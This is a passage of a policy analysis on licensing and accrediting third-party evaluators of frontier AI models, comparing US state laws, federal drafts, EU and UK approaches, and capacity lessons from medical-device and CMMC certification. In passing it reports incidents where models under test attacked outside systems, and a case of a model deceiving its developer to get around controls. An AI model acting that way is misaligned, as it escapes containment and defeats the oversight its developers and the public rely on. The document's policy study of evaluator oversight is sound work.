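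The statute mentions cybersecurity only in connection with suspending or terminating a designation, where the agency's procedures must consider "lapses in cybersecurity", among other things. An IVO could therefore be designated without showing that it can prevent a leak, then lose its designation because of one. The agency can add a security requirement for designation without new legislation, because the listed criteria are a minimum.

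SB 813 does not require companies to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. The main incentive is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

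An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for advanced safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July 1 hearing. Amendments in August removed the commission and the standards, leaving a duty to convene working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

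By December, California lawmakers were proposing the Assure Act. Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) reports that the bill would do this and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) also describes auditors stationed inside the companies. If the bill passes, California would be regulating something close to the embedded assessments that OpenAI and Anthropic now arrange for themselves, and a register built for audits of paperwork would be a weak check on auditors with that much access.

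### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois took the opposite approach to California by requiring audits without setting up a list of auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must hire an outside party every year to audit its compliance, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first meets that description, whichever is later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York had already imposed transparency and safety duties on large developers, but not an audit requirement. New York's legislature initially passed one, but negotiators later removed it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*.

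Under the Illinois act, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. But the developer decides whether a candidate meets these conditions, and no agency approves the choice in advance or can disqualify the auditor afterwards. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Any penalty for hiring an unqualified auditor would fall on the developer, which has the duty to hire a competent one.

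The audit report must name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the methods, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy, which gives the public some help in judging the choice of auditor.

Illinois handles secrecy better than California does. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. In return, the developer may limit note-taking and copying, require review on its premises and demand confidentiality. This protects the developer's secrets with very little administration. As with any private contract, though, a company with something to hide could set terms so strict that the auditor struggles to work. The auditor's right to all reasonably necessary materials limits this risk, but nobody has yet tested how much.

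The audit checks whether the developer complies with the act's requirements and with its own published safety framework, which is easier if the developer committed to little in that framework. The auditor mainly examines documents and controls, and the act doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to query a model.

The incident-reporting rules in the same act would not have covered most of the events of 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the definition includes stolen weights or loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from one incident. The intrusions by models at Irregular and UK AISI fell far below these thresholds. The Hugging Face case might have been covered by the definition's last item, which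 applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk. The duty to report falls on developers, so an evaluator that notices a problem first does not have to tell the state.

### Virginia and Massachusetts

As introduced, Virginia's HB 797 would have let organizations apply for an IVO license from the state's information technology agency, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026). The enacted version, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), instead requires a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for such organizations is feasible. The commission must consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist, how well current methods judge safety measures, what other states do, and what a framework would cost. It studies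 licensing only if it recommends a framework. Its report was due on November 1, 2026.

The commission's questions are in a sensible order, but Virginia gave it little money to answer them. The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a budget amendment, provides $25,000. Virginia currently sets no qualifications for these organizations and grants them no status that it could revoke.

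Massachusetts might become the first state to require tests of models instead of audits of companies. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that Section 164 of a Senate economic development bill would require developers to have independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that the evaluations would take place every four months and that Anthropic disagreed with other large technology firms about the measure. According to the headline of Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026), OpenAI warned that the proposal would cause confusion.

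The provision may well not become law. The House version of the bill, which passed 148 to 2 on July 8, contains nothing about frontier AI. The Senate passed its own version on July 24. Six negotiators began trying to reconcile the two at the end of that month and were still negotiating on December 3. The bill lapses if both chambers haven't agreed by January 5, 2027. The provision's prospects depend partly on the rest of a large economic package, so its failure would be weak evidence of what legislators think of AI testing.

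### Federal proposals

At the federal level, the most developed licensing plan is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Large frontier developers would have to hire independent verification organizations (IVOs) for "audits and assessments", and the director of CAISI, the federal center that tests models, would license and oversee these organizations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Auditors would need a license to do this work, whereas the license in Ohio's bill is optional.

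According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, the draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 through 2029 and give it special authority to hire technical experts. CAISI also knows more about frontier testing than a state registrar would, but it would be licensing organizations whose tests might contradict its own.

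Developers would report incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. A licensing body that receives such reports could use them to decide whether an auditor should keep its license. California's registrar receives complaints about auditors but no similar technical information.

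The draft would also restrict state law for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Depending on its final wording and date, the restriction could still be in force when California's register is due to open. Illinois prepared for a federal regime by letting developers comply with its act through a federal law it considers equivalent, provided that law also requires independent audits.

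Obernolte and Trahan later introduced part of the draft as a bill with independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main federal proposals at that time: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

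These bills would require approval mainly for models rather than for evaluators. The government would then have to decide which test results to trust, so it would need something like accreditation even if the bill never mentions it. If government employees do the testing, private auditors' qualifications matter less, but the government's own containment matters more. UK AISI's July tests showed that a public body can make containment mistakes.

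### Europe's criteria and its exception

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer than any American statute to describing a qualified evaluator. A signatory whose model could pose systemic risks must run its own tests and also bring in qualified independent evaluators. A qualified evaluator has significant expertise in the risk concerned, skill and experience in testing models, and appropriate information security. It must also agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. The signatory chooses the evaluator and judges whether it qualifies, with oversight from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

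A signatory can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the signatory searches for a qualified evaluator early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

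The second exception makes sense in a field with few evaluators, because otherwise a shortage of them could stop a release. But its effect depends on how "qualified" is defined. If the standard is vague, a developer can hire a weak evaluator. If the AI Office required an accreditation that almost nobody holds, developers could truthfully report that they had found no qualified evaluator, and the model would be released with less outside testing than before. This loss of scrutiny is *T* in the earlier inequality. The European rule could avoid it by letting a partly qualified evaluator work under the developer's supervision when no fully qualified one is available.

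Under the AI Act, which is binding, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself when information from the developer isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint experts to do this on its behalf, including members of its scientific panel. They must have relevant expertise, be independent of AI providers and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Commission can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

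Here the body that relies on the evaluation also chooses the expert who performs it, so the expert has no need to please the developer to get repeat work. But the legal criteria apply only to the expert as a person, so an expert who meets all of them could still run a hacking agent from a badly configured machine.

### Britain starts with people

The UK has no register or license for AI auditors. In its 2025 roadmap for trusted third-party AI assurance, the government considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes that assurance firms use, and accrediting the firms. Because the market is young and its methods are still changing, the government chose to start with the professionals, through a consortium that would draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. Certification or registration of individuals could follow.

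The best argument for this order is that a person's skills stay useful longer than a test method. An engineer who can tell a real capability from a lucky result can apply that skill to next year's model. A professional body could also expel members for misconduct, which would give them a reason to resist an employer who wants a favorable report.

Setting qualifications for auditors doesn't address the equipment they use. Irregular's engineers checked their fictional company's name before the tests and might well have passed a professional examination, but someone would still have had to test the machine's network connection. Britain's roadmap covers AI assurance as a whole, most of which involves nothing as hazardous as a hacking agent, so the omission is more understandable there than it would be in a rule for frontier evaluators.

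### Registering auditors before standards exist

Business groups opposed the American laws mainly because they thought the field wasn't ready. At a hearing on AB 1405, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce said that AI auditing lacks objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without them "will breed distrust", Citizen Portal reports. Several technology trade groups made a similar case in Illinois, where they pointed to the absence of certified auditors, auditing methods and agreed safety standards. (Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill.)

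The Business Software Alliance (2026) made this argument most fully in a letter about SB 813. It wrote that the bill does not require minimum experience, a record of comparable work, recognized accreditation or independent validation of an applicant's methods, yet customers and courts would treat a state designation as a mark of credibility. The group wanted California to rely on international accreditation, and to decide which uses of AI need an outside audit before deciding who may conduct one.

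The factual part of this claim is right. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group and not an industry one, also finds it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. AB 1405 itself requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

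Supporters answer that the field will mature faster with rules than without them. The Transparency Coalition's chief executive told the same California hearing that the register was "a good first step" and compared AI audits to audited financial statements. The group's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that California's two laws work together, with one producing standards and the other a register. The NYU Stern center calls the objection to the Illinois audits weak, partly because the first audits are not due until 2028, about a year and a half after the governor signed the act.

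The comparison with accounting helps the supporters less than they suggest, because financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to check a company's books against. The coalition cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had approved Enron's accounts, as evidence that auditors have their reputations at stake. They do, but Andersen was a licensed firm in a profession with mature standards, and Enron's investors still lost their money.

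The two laws also fit together less closely than "in tandem" suggests, because an auditor can join the register without meeting any of the criteria for an IVO. Two consultants who had never tested a frontier model could file a procedure citing respectable standards, pay the fee and receive a registration number. They would break the law if they took on an audit beyond their skills, but enforcement would depend on someone noticing and complaining.

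The advertising rules are the strongest evidence for the business groups. The agency's website must carry a prominent notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state. Registered auditors must clearly display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits, but the statute doesn't require the notice to appear beside it. A buyer who sees the number in a brochure may reasonably assume that the state has checked the auditor in some way. By contrast, the rules for facility clearances forbid contractors to advertise them.

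Still, the groups did not consistently support standards. The Business Software Alliance welcomed the August amendments that removed the state's standard-writing from SB 813, then complained that the bill left the criteria undefined. It would answer that standards should come from international bodies. For frontier AI, those bodies have so far produced a standard for certifying companies' management systems and early drafts on testing, but no accreditation scheme designed for evaluators of dangerous capabilities. Such a scheme could take years, and developers would keep choosing evaluators privately in the meantime.

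The objection is therefore a reason not to treat registration as a credential, but it isn't a reason to do without a list. A list of who conducts audits, with their methods and a place to report misconduct, is useful even if half the auditors on it are mediocre, because a buyer or journalist would have trouble compiling one today. California could solve most of the problem by requiring the disclaimer to appear next to the number. The agency can also adopt further professional standards for registered auditors, and SB 813 requires it to develop criteria for IVOs a year before the register opens. If it used those criteria to set a minimum standard for auditors of frontier developers, the laws would work together as supporters claim they do.

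### Whether rules for auditors fit evaluators

Most of these laws are written for auditors who compare a company's conduct with a document. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, and a law built around a framework naturally requires someone to check compliance with it. Testing whether a model can hack a network is different work, and it isn't always clear whether the auditor rules apply to evaluators who do it.

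In California, whether an evaluator must register under AB 1405 depends on what it examines. The state's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that filters will block help with biological weapons, and hires SecureBio to attack the filters. On a literal reading of AB 1405, SecureBio would have to register, because it would be assessing a system that the developer needs in order to comply with state law. If SecureBio instead tested a helpful-only model's knowledge of pathogens, it would probably not have to register, because it would be assessing the model and no control, even though this work involves more dangerous access.

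*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Clearer boundaries would be an easy place to start, and the agency has the power to write them into regulations before 2029.

The independence rules could also exclude the people best able to do the audits. AB 1405 bars an auditor from evaluating its own work, including any assessment it materially designed or ran for the audited company. This is a good rule in accounting and makes sense here too. But evaluators often help developers design tests, and a group that wrote a company's biology evaluation could not audit whether that evaluation satisfied the company's framework. In a field with only a few groups competent in biology, a developer that had worked with all of them would have no qualified auditor for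 that part of its framework.

SB 813 requires the agency to consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. A strict reading would count against embedded evaluators, who see more than other outside evaluators but work on the developer's machines, with accounts the developer can close. The agency could instead accept that evaluators must depend on the developer for access, and ask whether the developer can use that dependence to influence their conclusions. The statute's mention of contractual safeguards seems to allow this.

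The mismatch is clearest in the rules on record-keeping. A registered auditor in California must keep the documents that support its findings for at least ten years. That is reasonable for emails about a company's safety procedures, but the documents from a test of a helpful-only model may include transcripts in which the model explains how to make a pathogen more contagious. The law does not specify how the auditor must store them. Illinois allows the developer to forbid an auditor to retain or remove any materials. California intends its agency to accept audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere, but an auditor who followed a strict Illinois security protocol might not have the records that California requires. A secure archive on the developer's premises, which the auditor could enter but the developer could not alter, would serve the purpose of both rules, though it might not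 satisfy the wording of California's.

Few of these provisions would have changed what happened in 2026. METR's stolen key might have counted as a cybersecurity lapse under SB 813, which would have put METR's designation at risk after the theft. Irregular's open connection violated none of the state laws, unless the agency chose to treat a containment failure as a cybersecurity lapse too.

The Illinois act may offer an indirect way to get evaluators to isolate their tests. The annual audit it requires must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including which employees and contractors are responsible for carrying them out, and an evaluator that a developer hires is a contractor. If Anthropic wrote its August conditions for testing partners into its safety framework, an auditor could ask for the isolation checks that each partner ran before its tests and look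 for runs that had none. The evaluator would not need a license, and the developer would have a reason to care whether the checks were done, because the attorney general can penalize it for breaking its own framework. The developer would also have a reason to leave the conditions out of the framework, and nothing in the act clearly requires it to include them.

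## Whether a small and fast-moving field can carry the burden

California and Illinois have given AI auditors until 2028 or 2029 to prepare, but evaluators of unreleased models often get only days or weeks with a model before its release. An entry requirement could prevent some leaks and break-ins and still do more harm than good if the testing it delays is worth more than preventing those incidents.

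### How small the field is

There is no official register of frontier evaluators yet, so estimates of the field's size rely on scattered evidence. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that few outside organizations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Accounts of testing in 2026 name seven private groups (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Transluce, Goodfire and Redwood Research) and two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI. A complete list would probably include dozens of organizations rather than hundreds.

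The teams on each job are small too. One METR employee carried out the March review of Anthropic's monitoring system, and Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI. Some evaluators accept money or credits from developers, but those that refuse would have to pay for accreditation out of grants or other income.

Developers also share evaluators. Irregular was involved in tests of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, and METR works with Anthropic and OpenAI. If a shared evaluator has to stop work, several developers lose a tester at once.

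In known cases, evaluators have had between two days and about a week to produce results. Even the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues propose is short compared with the time it takes to get approval under existing systems.

| | Time to approval | Cost to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accreditation (UKAS) | Up to six months after the initial assessment | About £41,000 for the first cycle, based on a small soil laboratory |
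| US facility clearance | Roughly 154 days for Secret and 265 for Top Secret | No fee, but the applicant pays for a security officer, training and any secure rooms |
| US select agent registration | Sometimes years; 12 of the 15 applications under review in 2024 came from earlier years | $23,400 to $730,400 in the first year, by early official estimates |

Most evaluators could probably afford the accreditation fees of about £10,000 a year. The wait for approval is harder to manage. It matters most when a requirement first takes effect, because an evaluator that has been approved can run many tests under the same approval.

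### Twelve applicants and three assessment teams

Suppose a government requires every evaluator of unreleased models to pass an assessment, and twelve evaluators apply on the first day. The assessing body has three teams, and each team takes four months to assess one evaluator. The teams approve three evaluators every four months, so the last three wait 16 months. The average wait is ten months, including six months before the assessment starts.

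Developers would produce many models in that time. Accounts of the 2026 incidents mention seven Anthropic models in testing or use between January and early September: Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. At that pace, Anthropic alone would produce about a dozen models in sixteen months. If OpenAI, Google and Meta each worked half as fast, the four companies would produce about 30. This count is rough and includes a preview and some closely related models, but the last evaluators in the queue would still miss several generations.

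The loss depends on how much testing evaluators may do while they wait. If they may do none, the field loses 3 × (4 + 8 + 12 + 16) = 120 of its 192 evaluator-months, or 62.5 percent. If they may continue testing, it loses only the staff time spent on the assessments.

In the earlier hypothetical about a $500 million incident, the checks saved an average of $5 million a year and compliance cost $2 million. The net saving of $3 million a year comes to $4 million over sixteen months, or about $33,000 for each of the 120 lost evaluator-months. The checks would break even if each lost month were worth that much. Idle evaluators also cause no incidents, so if the risk falls in proportion to the amount of testing, the break-even value rises to about $68,000.

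A rule that stops evaluators from working while they wait is therefore worthwhile only if a month of an evaluator's work is worth less than $68,000 to the public. METR's three-week review exposed a serious gap in Anthropic's monitoring. Nobody can price that finding exactly, but it seems worth more than $68,000.

Doubling the number of assessment teams to six would cut the last evaluator's wait to eight months. But assessors need to understand frontier evaluations, and many people who understand them presumably already work for evaluators or developers. Six teams of three would take 18 of these people away from testing, and some would be assessing their former employer's competitors.

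Renewals could keep the queue from ever clearing. Singapore's accreditation for AI testers lasts 12 months. If approvals in this example also lasted 12 months and each renewal required a full four-month assessment, the three teams could complete only nine assessments a year, too few to keep all twelve evaluators approved. If each renewal took one month instead, the teams could renew all twelve and still assess six new applicants a year.

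### Europe's shortage of medical-device certifiers

The European Union created a queue when it tightened its rules for medical devices in 2017. Before selling any but the lowest-risk devices, a manufacturer generally needs a certificate from a notified body, a certifier designated by a national authority. The new regulation required these certifiers to get a new designation under stricter rules. In a December 2025 reform proposal, the European Commission acknowledged that very few had done so when the regulation took effect in May 2021.

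Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from the certifiers' European association, shows how the queue developed.

| End of year | Designated certifiers | Applications so far | Certificates so far | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 | 1,481 |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 | 3,774 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 | 7,176 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 | 9,666 |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 | 11,252 |
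| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 | 12,025 |

The counts of applications and certificates cover only the association's members, who made up 41 of the 52 certifiers in 2025. The last column overstates the backlog because it includes applications that certifiers refused. The difference between applications and certificates grew every year, even though the number of certifiers almost tripled in five years.

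A lack of certifiers was only one cause. The European Commission also blamed manufacturers' poor preparation and the decision to apply the stricter requirements to devices already on sale. *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, from the Portuguese technology center IPN, reports that most certifiers took 13 to 18 months to certify a product together with its maker's quality system. On average, the manufacturer's part of the work took up 58 percent of that time. In an 18-month case, that is more than ten months that extra certifiers could not have saved. Certifiers most often refused applications because they were incomplete.

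In 2023 the EU extended the deadline for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk class. Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time* describes a plan to save certifiers time by reassessing them every five years and no longer requiring the first reassessment after three. In May 2026 the Commission adopted a regulation to make certifiers more consistent, according to I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update*. An earlier draft set maximum times for each step, and IPN's *EU draft rules on Annex VII* reports that certifiers warned of unintended effects on quality, capacity and cost.

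The extension let manufacturers keep older devices on the market, as intended, but did little for manufacturers with new ones. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of the EU's device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the rules. Some of the dropped devices may have been poor, so the figure doesn't show how much patients lost.

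### The Pentagon's shortage of cybersecurity assessors

The US defense department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is closer to what AI evaluators would face. It requires contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to prove that they follow security rules already in their contracts. At the second level, which has 110 requirements, contractors with defense-related information were to pass an outside assessment every three years.

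GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) counted 92 authorized assessor firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. Another 14 firms were still waiting for the government assessment they had to pass before authorization. Smith (2026), in *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*, estimated that about 80,000 contractors needed certification. Assessing them all every three years would have required each authorized firm to complete about 290 assessments a year, more than one every working day.

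To ease the start, the department phased in the requirements, with self-assessments from November 2025 and outside assessments a year later. It also let assessor firms work before full accreditation, once the program's accreditation body had authorized them, and let senior officials waive assessments. GAO found that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors, and warned that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose.

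The assessors that contractors were waiting for were also poorly vetted. Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026) describes an inspector general's finding that the Defense Department had not effectively checked whether firms met every requirement before they received authorization.

On July 13, 2026, the Defense Department suspended Phase 2 of CMMC, four months before it was due to make outside assessments compulsory. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited more than 100,000 companies in need of assessment, about 100 approved assessors, and costs of over $7 billion a year for small and medium-sized businesses. The figure of 100 fits the number of assessment firms, not individual assessors. The department's *About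 CMMC* page says it is relying on self-assessments and some government-led assessments until it decides what to do.

More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the department's review supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the program's problems.

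In its reply to the review, The Cyber AB (2026), the program's accreditation body, argued that capacity would be sufficient by the end of 2028. It wrote that there were now over 110 firms and 1,100 assessors, and that about 2,000 contractors had earned certificates. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in the program's survival, but its argument that self-assessment had already failed has independent support, since the department created CMMC after its inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently follow the rules.

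As in Europe, many applicants weren't ready. *CMMC Bottleneck*, by ISI Defense, a company that sells help with compliance, estimates that assessors completed 125 certifications in February 2026 and could have completed 1,496. If those figures are right, most of the assessors' capacity was unused at that point. There were still too few of them for the planned program, since they would have needed about four and a half years at full capacity to certify 80,000 contractors.

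The assessment fee was only part of the cost. The Cyber AB, which had to meet the same 110 requirements, lists an outside IT provider, special cloud licenses, a practice assessment and a large set of documents among its main burdens. It says much of the documentation did little for security, while multi-factor authentication did the most. AI evaluators would probably also spend more preparing for an assessment than on the assessor's fee.

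### Would strict rules shrink the field?

Critics of strict entry rules expect some evaluators to give up. The European and American cases make this plausible, but they concern companies that sell products, and a company can drop one product and keep the rest. In AI testing, losing one group might remove most of the outside expertise on a particular risk. Strict rules could also slow the response to a new danger. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue that if a risk could cause harm soon and no adequate test exists, whoever can develop one fastest should do it. A new group with the right idea could spend that time waiting for approval.

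Large consultancies might also gain an advantage, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for any applicant. An accreditation that takes half of one employee's time uses 5 percent of staff time at a ten-person evaluator but only 0.05 percent at a consultancy with 1,000 employees. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article from a nonprofit that advocates independent verification of AI, warns that the largest incumbents could end up defining the field. CMMC offers some reassurance, since about 80 percent of its assessor firms are small businesses, according to The Cyber AB. But those firms could justify the investment because they had tens of thousands of potential customers, while frontier evaluators have only a handful of developers to serve.

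There is good evidence that a formal scheme can freeze its methods. CMMC uses the 2020 version of a NIST standard. NIST replaced that version in May 2024, but GAO found in March 2026 that the program had not adopted the new one. Officials expected updates to training and exams to take up to another year after any rule change. A similar delay would be serious in AI testing, where the advice on unsolvable tasks changed within three months in 2026.

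A scheme can reduce this problem by setting goals and leaving the method to the evaluator. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that standards could require an evaluation to "accomplish these specific goals" without prescribing an exact test. Assessors would then have to judge whether an unfamiliar method meets the goal, which takes more skill than following a checklist and would worsen the shortage of assessors.

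### What a shared credential might save

Supporters reply that developers already vet evaluators, and that one credential could replace many of these checks. If twelve evaluators each worked with four developers, the developers would carry out 48 reviews, whereas an accreditor would carry out twelve. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that accreditation is the first piece of infrastructure he would build, because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". But Brown was talking about AI assurance in general, and frontier developers need accreditation less than an ordinary business does because they employ people who can judge an evaluator's work.

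The savings also depend on whether anyone accepts the credential in place of their own checks. Firms that assess contractors under CMMC must pass the same kind of Level 2 assessment as the contractors, yet The Cyber AB complains that the firms cannot use the result to qualify for defense contracts. AI developers might likewise keep doing their own reviews, particularly of how an evaluator protects their secrets, and accreditation would then add to the burden.

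A legal requirement may attract money and people. For example, the number of certified CMMC assessors grew from 633 to over 1,100 in about eight months. Thurnherr and colleagues include accreditation among twelve measures for building a market of evaluators, along with help arranging access to models. But a legal requirement mainly benefits evaluators that charge for their work. A nonprofit that refuses developers' fees would face the new costs without the new income, unless a government or foundation covered them.

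Governments can also withdraw the demand they create. CMMC's assessor firms had been investing for years when the department suspended the requirement, and The Cyber AB says the firms could not survive another long pause unless existing certificates keep their value and assessments continue.

The best argument for entry checks is that one weak evaluator can halt other evaluators' testing as well as its own, as happened when Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations in the summer. Preventing an incident therefore also saves the testing that would have stopped afterwards, a benefit the earlier inequality leaves out. But if an incident halted all twelve evaluators in the queue example for a month, the field would lose 12 evaluator-months, a tenth of what it would lose if nobody could test while waiting for approval. So avoiding such pauses justifies a quick check much more easily than a long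 one.

### What the field could bear

The evidence suggests that a small field could meet an entry requirement if evaluators may keep working while they apply. Barring them until they complete a full assessment would probably do more harm than good. Both governments expected too much of assessors and applicants at once and had to pull back. When the American government did so, contractors largely went back to checking themselves, which was the problem the program was meant to solve. A more modest requirement that stayed in force would have protected more information than the ambitious one the government suspended.

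Simply giving existing evaluators extra years to comply, as Europe did with existing devices, would be a mistake. Irregular and UK AISI were already established evaluators when models in their environments attacked outside systems. Provisional approval should therefore depend on a few checks that take hours or days, such as whether a test machine can reach the internet and whether someone can revoke a lost key immediately. The slower review of methods and records can take place while the evaluator works.

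Publishing the requirements well before they take effect would probably help as much as hiring more assessors, because applicants caused so much of the delay. Governments would still need to pay for some assessors and might have to subsidize the smallest nonprofits.

Neither case shows how many AI evaluators would leave for good, and those departures could matter more than the first queue. If two of the twelve evaluators in the example left because the requirement wasn't worth the trouble, the field would lose 24 evaluator-months every year. After five years, the total would reach 120 evaluator-months, the same as the loss from the queue at its worst.

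## Who should decide which evaluators get access

Developers still mostly decide which evaluators meet the requirements for access to frontier models, and a recent agreement with the US government keeps it that way. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83* as voluntary commitments. On December 3, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

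The accord also doesn't define the qualifications or independence an auditor needs. Desai (2026) raises this objection in *Schellman CEO*, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules. The companies also promised controls to stop models from entering outside systems unexpectedly, but nobody has to check whether the auditor's test machines meet that standard.

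Three other bodies could decide instead: an industry or professional body, a private accreditor under public oversight, or a government agency.

### The developer

A developer can justifiably turn away careless evaluators, but it also has an incentive to turn away harsh ones. Outsiders can't easily tell why an evaluator was turned away, because a company rarely has to explain its decision not to renew a contract. The Frontier Model Forum would let developers engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce "meaningful test signals". That is sensible advice on method, but it leaves the company to judge which signals are meaningful.

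The case for letting the developer decide is that it knows the model best, bears the loss from any theft and can act within a day. A company that wants the public's trust also has some reason to hire a demanding evaluator, since praise from a lenient one is worth little. But this incentive works only if customers can tell demanding evaluators from lenient ones. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, speaking at a 2024 workshop, pointed to the lack of clear frameworks showing which evaluators are trustworthy and in what areas. Until someone other than the developer assesses evaluators, a developer gets about as much credit for hiring a weak one as a strong one.

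### An industry or professional body

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines whether turning it into a profession would help. A professional body could set exams, write a code of conduct and expel members. Its members would also decide who may join, so they might set standards low enough for every existing member to meet, or high enough to keep out competitors.

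Professions also tend to define a job in terms of the work they already do. *AI assessments*, from the international accountancy body ACCA, presents accountants as already equipped to evaluate systems and interpret data. That is plausible for checking a developer's records but much less plausible for judging a biology test.

The AI Evaluator Forum is the closest thing frontier evaluators have to a professional body, but its independence standard, AEF-1, has loopholes. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under test but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. It also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A philanthropist with shares in one developer could therefore fund an evaluator that tests that developer and its rivals. A revised standard could close both loopholes, but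 the forum would still be judging its own members.

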